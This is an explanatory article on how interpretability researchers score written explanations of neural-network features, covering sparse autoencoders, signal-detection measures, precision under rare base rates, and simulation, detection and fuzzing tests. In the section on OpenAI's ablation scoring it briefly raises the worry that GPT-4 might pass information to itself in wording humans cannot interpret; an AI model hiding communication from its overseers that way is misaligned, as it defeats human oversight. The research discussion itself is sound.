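# Scoring feature explanations as detectors with hit and false-alarm rates

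## Features, explanations and the four outcomes of a yes-or-no test

A feature explanation is a short written description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", of the inputs that make one internal quantity of a neural network active. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to account for a model's behaviour through its internal computations, use these explanations to label quantities inside large language models. There are millions of these quantities, too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have one language model, the explainer, write each explanation and a second, the scorer, use it to predict when the quantity is active. Readers can then judge how far to trust the label by counting the scorer's right and wrong predictions.

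### What a feature is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. While it processes a token, each layer of the model holds a long list of numbers called its activations. Most neurons, the individual units of the network, respond to several unrelated kinds of text, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. This makes single neurons hard to explain, so many researchers work from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. A network can hold more of these directions than it has neurons if the directions are nearly at right angles to one another.

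A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from that list:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

Here b is a constant and each dᵢ is a direction. Feature i is fᵢ(x), a number that is either zero or positive, and it is active on a token when that number is above zero. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂ while also penalising activity, so that the SAE rebuilds each vector from a few features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, penalised the total size of the feature values. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models,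 penalised the number of active features and gave each feature a learned threshold below which its value becomes zero.

Most SAE features are inactive on almost every token. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs have between 16,000 and a million features, with roughly 10 to 150 active at once. Dividing the number of active features by the total gives the average rate at which a feature is active. That rate is below one token in 100,000 for the Claude SAE and close to one in 100 for the smallest Gemma SAEs with the most active features.

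The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the 34-million-feature SAE. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other monuments and similar bridges. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its maximum value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge, which is why people hope to use features to steer models. However, an SAE only approximates the model it was fitted to. About 65 per cent of this SAE's features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

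### How an explainer writes an explanation

Paulo and colleagues built a pipeline that illustrates the usual steps. They ran the model and its SAE over ten million tokens of general text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and noted the strength of each activation. They gave the excerpts to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and asked it to describe concisely what the excerpts had in common. For a feature that was active in phrases about returning, circling back and retreating, the model described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features this way costs about 200 dollars.

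The explainer in this pipeline works only from excerpts on which the feature is active. Forty passages about the Golden Gate Bridge fit the explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge", but they fit "bridges", "landmarks" and "places in California" equally well, and the prompt includes no passages without the feature to rule out these broader explanations. The choice of excerpts can also make explanations too narrow. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, they got crisp explanations that didn't cover the rest of the feature's activity. Using the whole range sometimes gave explanations too broad to mean much.

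An explanation is therefore a hypothesis about a feature, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) put it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They count selected active examples as weak evidence for a label, and correct predictions on unseen texts, both active and inactive, as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, which are inactive texts that resemble active ones, and proof that the explanation separates the feature from similar features. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) also insist that the test texts must not overlap with those the explainer worked from, since an explanation can fit those texts without fitting any others.

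The older way to check an explanation was to have a scorer predict the feature's strength on every token, then correlate the predictions with the true values. Paulo and colleagues proposed asking the scorer only for a yes or a no. They reasoned that a feature is zero on nearly every input, so most of its variation is in whether it is on or off.

A test of predicted activity measures only how well an explanation describes the inputs that activate a feature. A feature can also affect what the model writes next, and that effect may be easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description of its inputs exists.

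### The four outcomes

The test compares whether a feature is actually active on a text with a scorer's prediction. The scorer reads the explanation and the text, then answers yes or no. Running the model and its SAE on the text shows where the feature is active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) states the usual rule, which counts a passage as active if the feature is above zero on at least one token. Some researchers count only the top few per cent of activations, which changes which passages count as active and so can change every score.

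Suppose a feature is active on one text in 10,000. The scorer, working from the explanation, answers yes on 90 per cent of the active texts and 5 per cent of the inactive ones. A million texts drawn at random then divide as follows.

| | Scorer answers yes | Scorer answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Feature inactive | 49,995 false alarms | 949,905 correct rejections | 999,900 |

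The names come from signal detection theory, a body of work on decisions under uncertainty that grew out of experimental psychology and statistics. Two rates sum up the table, one from each row:

- hit rate H = hits / (hits + misses) = 0.90
- false-alarm rate F = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = 0.05

Statisticians also call H the recall or sensitivity, and they call 1 − F, the correct-rejection rate, the specificity.

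Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. In the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) describes a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time. That person gets a perfect score, but so would someone with total amnesia who habitually says yes. Wixted calls testing on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. Likewise, the explanation "any text at all" would score perfectly on a test containing only texts that activate the feature.

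Balanced accuracy guards against this by averaging the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. It equals (H + 1 − F)/2, or 0.925 in the example. An explanation scores 0.5 if the answer is always yes or always no. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses balanced accuracy to score yes-or-no verdicts, whereas *Unstable Features* uses plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. The two scores are equal when half the test texts are active and usually differ otherwise.

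### Telling ability apart from readiness to answer yes

A scorer that answers yes at the slightest resemblance will have many hits and many false alarms. A cautious scorer will have few of either, even if both are equally good at telling active texts from inactive ones. Signal detection theory separates the two traits with a simple model, which *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out for a human memory task. Applied to a scorer, it runs like this. Each text yields some amount of evidence that it matches the explanation. Across active texts the evidence follows a normal curve centred on d′/2, and across inactive texts it follows a curve of the same width centred on −d′/2. The scorer answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off c. With Φ(a) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a, this gives

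H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

The function z undoes Φ. It turns a share into the matching number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.05) = −1.64. Applying z to both equations and then subtracting or adding them isolates the two unknowns:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The first number, d-prime, measures how far apart the scorer holds active and inactive texts, in standard deviations. The second, the criterion, measures how much evidence the scorer demands before it answers yes. Zero is neutral, a negative value means a readiness to say yes, and a positive value means caution. In the example d′ = 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93 before rounding, and c is about 0.18. This scorer separates the texts well and leans slightly towards no, as one can also see from its missing 10 per cent of active texts while wrongly accepting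 only 5 per cent of inactive ones. (The tables in Wixted's article print c without the minus sign, although the text around them treats negative values as a leaning towards yes, in line with the formula here.)

Balanced accuracy blurs this distinction. Wixted compares a person with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 to one with H = 0.98 and F = 0.50. Their balanced accuracies are 0.84 and 0.74, yet both have a d-prime of about 2, and they differ only in how readily they say yes. Balanced accuracy can also be nearly the same for language models that say yes at very different rates. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an outside tool when it should. Two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even where it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should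 not have.

Separating d-prime from the criterion can help diagnose problems with an explanation's score. If d-prime is high and the criterion is far from zero, changing the scorer's instructions may be enough. If d-prime is low, the problem is the explanation or the scorer's understanding of it. But the criterion depends on the explanation as well as the scorer. An explanation as loose as "common nouns" will raise both hits and false alarms, however careful the scorer is. Dong and colleagues add that a criterion computed this way depends on the mix of examples in the test, so its values on different sets of texts cannot be compared.

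The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Wixted describes a standard correction, which sets F to 0.5/N when there are no false alarms among N inactive texts. The assumption of equal widths is harder to correct for, and it may not hold for a language model reading explanations.

AUROC avoids that assumption. It needs a scorer that returns a graded answer, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no. Moving the cut-off from strict to lenient traces a curve of H against F, and AUROC is the area under it. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If the equal-width model held, a d-prime of 2.93 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98.

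### What happens when the feature is rare

By every measure so far the explanation in the example looks good. Precision asks something else, namely how many of the scorer's yes answers are correct:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate, or 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Precision and F1 both depend on how many inactive texts the test contains. When Paulo and colleagues compared methods of writing explanations, they scored each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive texts. The example would produce 90 hits and 5 false alarms on such a set. The table compares that even mix with the million natural texts.

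| Score | 100 active, 100 inactive | One million natural texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| d-prime | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.002 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.004 |

On natural text, the 90 hits come with about 50,000 false alarms, so only one yes in roughly 560 is right. Plain accuracy rises anyway, and it would be higher still for a scorer that ignored the explanation and always answered no. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general rule that always predicting the common outcome earns an accuracy of one minus the base rate, which here is 0.9999. Balanced accuracy can also mislead. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early cancer, warns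 that a detector with good balanced accuracy can still overwhelm its users with false alarms when the disease is rare.

With p for the base rate, the share of all texts on which the feature is active, precision on natural text is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

Precision reaches one half when the two terms in its denominator are equal, which means F = Hp/(1 − p). With H at 0.90 and p at 0.0001, F must be about 0.00009, or one false alarm in every 11,000 inactive texts. The scorer would need a d-prime of about 5.0 to achieve both rates. With d-prime still at 2.93, a stricter criterion could also raise precision to one half, but the scorer would then catch only 8 per cent of the active texts.

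A test on 100 inactive texts cannot detect rates this small. Even if a scorer raises no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate might be as high as 3 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent confidence bound, and at that rate its precision on natural text would be about 0.003. Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive texts can separate bad explanations from decent ones, but even a result with no false alarms leaves precision in ordinary use almost entirely unknown.

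One text in 10,000 is a realistic base rate. Paulo and colleagues put each SAE feature as active in less than 0.01 per cent of relevant contexts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses rates from about three in a million to six in a hundred to imitate the spread found in practice. Some features are active far more often. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports one, in a close relative of the SAE, that is active on more than half of all tokens, and gives F1 scores adjusted for frequency alongside the ordinary ones. The base rate also depends on whether tokens or passages are counted. If its activations were scattered at random, a feature active on one token in 10,000 would be active on about one 32-token passage in 300.

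A precision of 0.002 matters more for some uses than for others. A yes from the scorer still makes activity 18 times as likely as it was before, so it does give information about the feature. When two explanations of the same feature are tested on the same texts, the one with the higher ratio H/F has the higher precision, whatever the base rate. But someone who uses the explanation to search a large collection for active texts will find almost nothing but false alarms.

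AUPRC extends precision to graded answers. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off moves, usually calculated by going down the ranked list and adding up each gain in recall multiplied by the precision at that point. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the base rate, which is 0.0001 in the example, and an AUROC of 0.5. Statisticians disagree over which measure to prefer when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the ROC curve invites people to misread specificity and overrate a classifier. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common belief that AUPRC is generally better and show that it can unduly reward improvements in groups where positives are more frequent. The disagreement is smaller than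 it looks, because AUROC measures how well the scorer ranks texts whatever the base rate, while AUPRC reflects the precision a user would see at one particular base rate. An AUPRC from an even mix therefore describes performance when half of all texts activate the feature.

### Two directions of prediction

Above, the feature's activity is the ground truth and the explanation supplies the prediction. Many researchers instead treat the presence of a concept as the ground truth and ask whether the feature detects it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page introduces features to the public this way, as detectors that activate for a concept. Reversing the roles swaps misses with false alarms, and therefore recall with precision, but leaves hits and correct rejections unchanged. In the table, a text has the concept if the scorer answers yes to it.

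| Share, with its value on natural text | Activity is the fact | Concept is the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Of texts where the feature is active, those with the concept (0.90) | recall | precision |
| Of texts with the concept, those where the feature is active (0.002) | precision | recall |

Oikarinen and colleagues call the two directions simulation and classification. In their example, a neuron is active on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right explanation is "pets", while "animals" covers all six pictures. If the neuron's activity is the fact to be predicted, "animals" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. If the concept is the fact to be predicted, the two scores are swapped. A reader who mistakes the direction will conclude that "animals" is too narrow, when it is too broad.

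F1 and plain accuracy are the same either way, but balanced accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC differ. On the even mix of 200 texts, balanced accuracy moves only from 0.925 to 0.926. On the million natural texts, it drops from 0.925 to 0.501, hardly better than guessing, even though the four counts are unchanged.

Papers use the word "sensitivity" for different rates. Templeton and colleagues use it for how reliably the feature activates on text that fits the explanation, which is precision as defined here. They use "specificity" for how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, which is the hit rate H. Paulo and colleagues use "sensitivity" in its ordinary sense, for predictions of feature activity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test in the reverse direction, measuring how often a feature activates on new texts that resemble its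 known active examples. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also tests in the reverse direction, using artificial data with known true concepts and treating each SAE unit as a classifier for one of them.

Someone judging an explanation wants to know whether it predicts the feature's activity, while someone who plans to use a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm wants to know whether it activates on all harmful requests. Tian and colleagues point out that the feature's active examples alone cannot show the latter. Both users care about texts that fit the explanation but leave the feature inactive. Such a text may mean that the explanation is too broad, or that the explanation is fair and the feature has gaps, as when a mathematics feature stays off on algebra because a narrower algebra feature is active instead. The four counts are the same in both cases. For this reason, Tian and colleagues leave explanations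 out of their test and have a language model write new texts directly from the active examples.

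## Simulation: predicting the activation of every token

Before researchers scored explanations by yes-or-no answers, they had a language model predict an activation for every token. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, May 2023) introduced this method. The researchers applied it to neurons, not SAE features, in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, a far larger model, wrote the explanations and made the predictions.

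### From activations to a score

The researchers ran tens of thousands of 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), they set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then read the excerpts as a list of tokens, each paired with its number, and wrote a short explanation.

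In the next step the scorer, which Bills and colleagues call the simulator, read the explanation and a test text without any activations. It predicted a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions, p, and the true activations, a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

The sums run over every token of every test text, and ā and p̄ are averages over all those tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Pooling the tokens allows the score to include texts where the neuron is never active, which have no correlation of their own because the true activations don't vary.

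The test set contained five texts on which the neuron was most strongly active and five drawn at random. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on random texts alone, but as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, neurons are active so rarely that a few random texts give a poor sample of their activity. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no short explanation that fits all of a neuron's behaviour. Top-and-random sampling tests whether an explanation accounts for the strongest activations, which is an easier standard to meet. The random texts are included to penalise explanations that predict activity everywhere.

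### A worked case

Suppose a neuron is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The test set has three short texts: "Please don't stop reading", "They won't stop here" and "Rain fell on Tuesday". Each word counts as one token. The true activation is 10 on the first "stop", 4 on the second and zero on the other ten tokens. The table gives the score for several sets of predictions.

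| Prediction for the first "stop" (true value 10) | Prediction for the second "stop" (true value 4) | Predictions elsewhere | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 on "don't" and "won't", otherwise 0 | −0.18 |

Dividing the first row's predictions by four leaves the score unchanged. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* proves that multiplying all predictions by any positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change r. A simulator can therefore be wrong about the size of every activation and still score 1, as in the third row. This is convenient because an explanation in words rarely implies a particular size.

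Large activations dominate the score. The token with an activation of 10 contributes 78 per cent of the squared variation in the true activations. A simulator that finds only this token misses one of the two active tokens, yet it scores slightly higher than one that finds both and rates them equally. A simulator that finds only the weaker token scores 0.30, although both one-token simulators have a hit rate of 0.5 in a yes-or-no test on tokens.

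The predictions in the table's first, third and last rows would all get full marks on a yes-or-no test of which of the three texts activate the neuron, even though the last row puts the activity on the wrong word. Simulation gives the three rows different scores because it also measures the strength and position of the activity. The score rises from 0.91 to 1.00 when the predictions follow the difference between 10 and 4, and it falls when the simulator finds the right text but the wrong token.

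*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* makes this second point exact by splitting r into two parts. One depends on how well the predictions follow each text's average activation, and the other on how well they follow the rises and falls within texts. In the example, predicting each text's true average for all four of its tokens would score only 0.36.

### Explanations that are too broad

The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this neuron, but it gives the same predictions as the correct explanation because every "stop" in the test set follows a negation. Both explanations score 0.91. If "The bus stop closed" replaces the sentence about rain, the broad explanation produces a false alarm on "stop" and its score falls to 0.70. The correct explanation still scores 0.91.

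A real test set seldom contains such a sentence. If "stop" without a negation occurs once in 10,000 tokens, five random texts of 64 tokens have about a 3 per cent chance of including one. The top texts may also contain one, but they are chosen because the neuron is strongly active on them, which doesn't make a counterexample likely. EleutherAI, a research group that later worked on scoring, uses a "stop" feature of this kind to argue that simulation is biased towards recall.

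Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. They also tried a remedy, which OpenAI summarises in its announcement of the work. GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to an explanation, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the explanation to fit, which raised scores. The gain may understate the benefit, because narrowing "the word 'stop'" to the correct explanation raises the score only if the test text includes a case where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

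Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, say that automatic explanations of SAE features still tend to be too broad, a problem also seen with GPT-2's neurons. They search for hard negatives instead of relying on a model to invent counterexamples.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger subject models. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) quote an average of 0.151 and note that the most common scores in most layers were close to zero. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found a similar mean, 0.160, in a sample of 400 neurons. It also found cues in the test sets that can be used without an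 explanation.

More than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took this to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanations accounted for most of the neurons' top-activating behaviour. The restriction to top-activating behaviour matters because half of the test texts came from the top of each neuron's range. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of the variance in activation unexplained, even after the best rescaling of the predictions. OpenAI added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates in even the most confident explanations.

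Low scores had several possible causes. One was poor explanations, since human explanations were better than GPT-4's and more capable explainers earned higher scores. Another was the simulator, whose predictions improved with model size but stayed below human performance. Some neurons may also have no short explanation. To test this, Bills and colleagues looked for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for neurons. The gain shows that scores depend heavily on the choice of unit, although the procedure selected the directions for the same quantity that the score measures.

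Correlation was a substitute for a more demanding test, which Bills and colleagues called ablation scoring. In that test, the researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measure how much its next-token probabilities change. They compare this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

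The change is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over tokens. A score of 1 means that the simulated neuron works as well in the model as the real one, and 0 means that it works no better than a constant. The size of the predictions does matter here, so the researchers must convert the 0-to-10 scale into the neuron's own units. Ablation scoring took too much computation for routine use, and Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable proxy. They also confirmed that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, which is evidence against the worry that GPT-4 was passing information to itself in wording that humans could not interpret.

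### Running the simulator

The faster of the two main ways to obtain the predictions needs only a single pass through the simulator. The prompt lists the tokens of a text with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. Because a language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position it reads, the pass gives the probability of each number from 0 to 10 at every "unknown". The prediction is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. If the simulator assigns probabilities of 50 per cent to 0, 30 per cent to 6 and 20 per cent to 10, the prediction is 3.8.

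The slower method predicts each token's activation with a separate prompt that ends at that token. Scoring an explanation on ten texts of 64 tokens then takes 640 requests instead of ten. Scoring one explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL takes almost 200 million requests instead of about three million.

Both ways need the model's probabilities, so Choi and colleagues could not use most proprietary models as simulators. A third way needs no probabilities and asks the model to copy out the text with a number after each token. It works with any model that can follow the instruction, but it yields only whole numbers, and a copying mistake can spoil the predictions for an entire text.

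Even the single-pass version was too slow for Choi and colleagues, who wanted to compare many candidate explanations of each neuron. Only a large model could do the task well without special training, and the list of tokens and placeholders made each prompt long. A yes-or-no scorer produces much less output, which is one reason Paulo and colleagues looked for tests that needed less computation.

### Trained simulators and other later versions

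Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, solved the speed problem by training a small simulator. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to read a description followed by ordinary text and output an activation from 0 to 10 at each token. Good training data would pair activations with accurate descriptions, which take a lot of work to write by hand. The team therefore trained a first simulator on unranked machine-written descriptions, used it to pick the best description of each neuron in a new sample, and trained a second simulator on the chosen descriptions.

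They used this simulator to score 25 candidate descriptions of positive activity and 25 of negative activity for each of the 458,752 neurons in the same Llama model, and kept the best in each set. For one neuron, a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. Simulation can evidently tell a specific description from an uninformative one when the test texts contain the pattern.

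The scores also depend heavily on the simulator. On 100 neurons, the chosen machine-written descriptions averaged 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with a prompted Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost nine times the size. A human expert's descriptions averaged 0.55 and 0.34. The machine's descriptions scored higher with both simulators, but changing the simulator moved the averages by more than 0.2, several times the gap between machine and human. Scores from different simulators therefore cannot be compared directly. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to a person, and so give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to human readers.

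Their test set also combined top and random texts, but with 20 top texts and only five random ones. Other researchers relied less on the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues tested simulation on SAE features with texts from ten bands of activation strength. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), on vision models, computed the correlation over an entire test set of 10,000 inputs. The earlier *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) had extended simulation to images. Its simulator was SigLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a phrase.

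The score has changed little. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses it to judge models that describe their own features, and *NeuronScope* (2026) uses it to judge explanations of neurons with several meanings. But papers that report simulation scores may not all run the same test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes its simulation predictions as token-level, but it prompts Google's Gemini Flash to predict how strongly a feature would activate "on each text". If those texts are longer than one token, the score no longer measures whether the simulator found the right word.

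Choi and colleagues built a tool for inspecting and steering Llama with the descriptions. Pilot experiments with the tool persuaded them that they needed a score based on precision, unlike their own, because steering benefits from descriptions that also rule out related contexts where the neuron is not relevant.

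## Detection, fuzzing and other classification tests

Simulation measures how well a scorer can predict a feature's strength on every token. Paulo and colleagues argue for an easier standard, which treats an explanation as a binary classifier that separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Because SAE features are rarely active, a simple predictor could capture most of a feature's variance by predicting zero where the explanation doesn't fit and the feature's average nonzero value where it does.

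A short calculation shows when this holds. Suppose the feature is active on a share p of tokens, and its values on those tokens have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its total variance is p(1 − p)μ² + pσ². The first term comes from the feature switching on and off, and a perfect yes-or-no predictor captures all of it. The second comes from differences in strength among active tokens, which the predictor misses. The share of variance captured is therefore

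(1 − p)μ² / [(1 − p)μ² + σ²].

In the "don't stop" example, with activations of 10 and 4 on two of twelve tokens, the yes-or-no predictor captures 82 per cent of the variance. For a very rare feature, this share approaches μ²/(μ² + σ²), which doesn't depend on p. If the active values vary so much that σ equals μ, the predictor captures at most half of the variance, however sparse the feature is. The argument therefore holds only if the active values are fairly similar as well as rare.

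Paulo and colleagues also argue that telling inactive texts from active ones matters more than predicting activation strength, because inactive texts are so much more common. Five of OpenAI's ten test texts were random, so they overstate the case when they describe simulation as a test that ignores inactive texts. Still, five random texts seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad, and yes-or-no answers take little enough compute to collect on a hundred.

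### Detection

In a detection test, the scorer reads an explanation and a few short texts in shuffled order, with no marks showing where the feature is active. It returns a list with a 1 for each text it expects to activate the feature and a 0 for each of the others. Paulo and colleagues show it five texts at a time and repeat the process until it has judged them all.

The score is the share of correct answers. EleutherAI, which published an early version of the test in July 2024, used 50 active and 20 inactive texts per feature and corrected for the imbalance by using balanced accuracy. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each, so they didn't need the correction. Both versions used equal numbers of active texts from each of ten bands of activation strength, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. In the later version, a random explanation scored about 0.51 and the median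 explanation from the pipeline scored 0.74.

One of the worked examples at the start of the prompt uses the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The sample answer accepts a text about a tight end and another about tackles and a guard, but rejects one about a defensive end. Nothing in the explanation justifies treating a defensive end differently from a tackle. When an explanation is vague, the scorer has to guess which texts match it, and those guesses affect the score.

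A detection test ignores which token activates the feature, so it suits features that respond to a topic or a type of document. But this also means an explanation can score well by describing the setting in which a feature is active, even if it is wrong about the feature itself.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests whether an explanation fits the specific tokens on which a feature is active. The researcher marks some of the tokens in each text, and the scorer again returns a 1 if the explanation fits every marked token and a 0 if it doesn't. In some texts the marked tokens are ones on which the feature is active, and in others they are tokens on which it is not. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program random inputs to find its faults.

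What a false alarm means depends on how the researcher places the wrong marks. EleutherAI took seven active texts from each band of activation strength and marked five correctly. In the other two, it marked inactive tokens at random, using as many marks as an average text contains. All 70 texts activated the feature, so a false alarm meant accepting wrongly marked tokens in an active text. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), half of the texts were active and correctly marked, a quarter were active with wrong marks, and a quarter were inactive with random marks.

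EleutherAI found that its scorer, Llama 3 70B, failed badly on wrongly marked texts, and suspected that the task was too hard for the model. The wrong marks were random and should have been easy to reject, since an explanation about verbs seldom fits a comma or a place name. Later work has raised further doubts about the stability of fuzzing scores.

One explanation from Paulo and colleagues shows how much fuzzing and detection scores can differ. It describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B as responding to verbs that connect a subject with further details, typically in formal or descriptive writing. The feature is active on "is needed" in a sentence about the Magento software and on "is" in a remark about correct syntax. The scorer correctly accepted those words when they were marked, and the explanation got a fuzzing score of 0.90.

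The explanation's detection score was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Almost every English sentence has a verb that links a subject to something, so the explanation gives the scorer little help in choosing between texts. The scorer rejected the two active sentences above and accepted inactive ones, including one saying that preventing larger issues "is better in the long run". With equal numbers of active and inactive texts, a score of 0.43 means the hit rate was 14 percentage points below the false-alarm rate. The explanation identifies the kind of token but not the contexts in which that token activates the feature, and the fuzzing score alone would not reveal this.

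Fuzzing is also easier than simulation, even though both concern tokens. Another explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. To do well on fuzzing, the scorer mostly had to distinguish marked links from other marked text. A simulator had to work out which parts of each link activated the feature, which the explanation didn't specify.

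### Surprisal and embedding scores

The scorer can also provide a graded measure of fit without answering a question. Surprisal scoring uses a base language model, one trained only to predict text, and measures how much an explanation helps it to predict each test text. If x is the text, z the explanation and z̃ a fixed placeholder, the information value of the explanation is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃).

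Here p is the probability that the model gives to the whole text after reading the explanation or the placeholder. Paulo and colleagues used the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences" and a base version of Llama 3.1 70B. Subtracting the second term accounts for some texts being easy to predict whatever comes before them. The prompt first shows several descriptions, each followed by matching sentences, so that the model can infer that a description is about the text that follows it.

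A good explanation should have a higher information value on active texts than on inactive ones. The surprisal score is the AUROC when texts are ranked by this value. Suppose two active texts have values of 6 and 1, and two inactive texts have values of 2 and −1. The active text has the higher value in three of the four active–inactive pairs, so the score is 0.75.

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. An embedding model turns the explanation and each test text into vectors, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The researcher ranks the texts by their cosine similarity to the explanation, then computes the AUROC. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with seven billion did not do significantly better.

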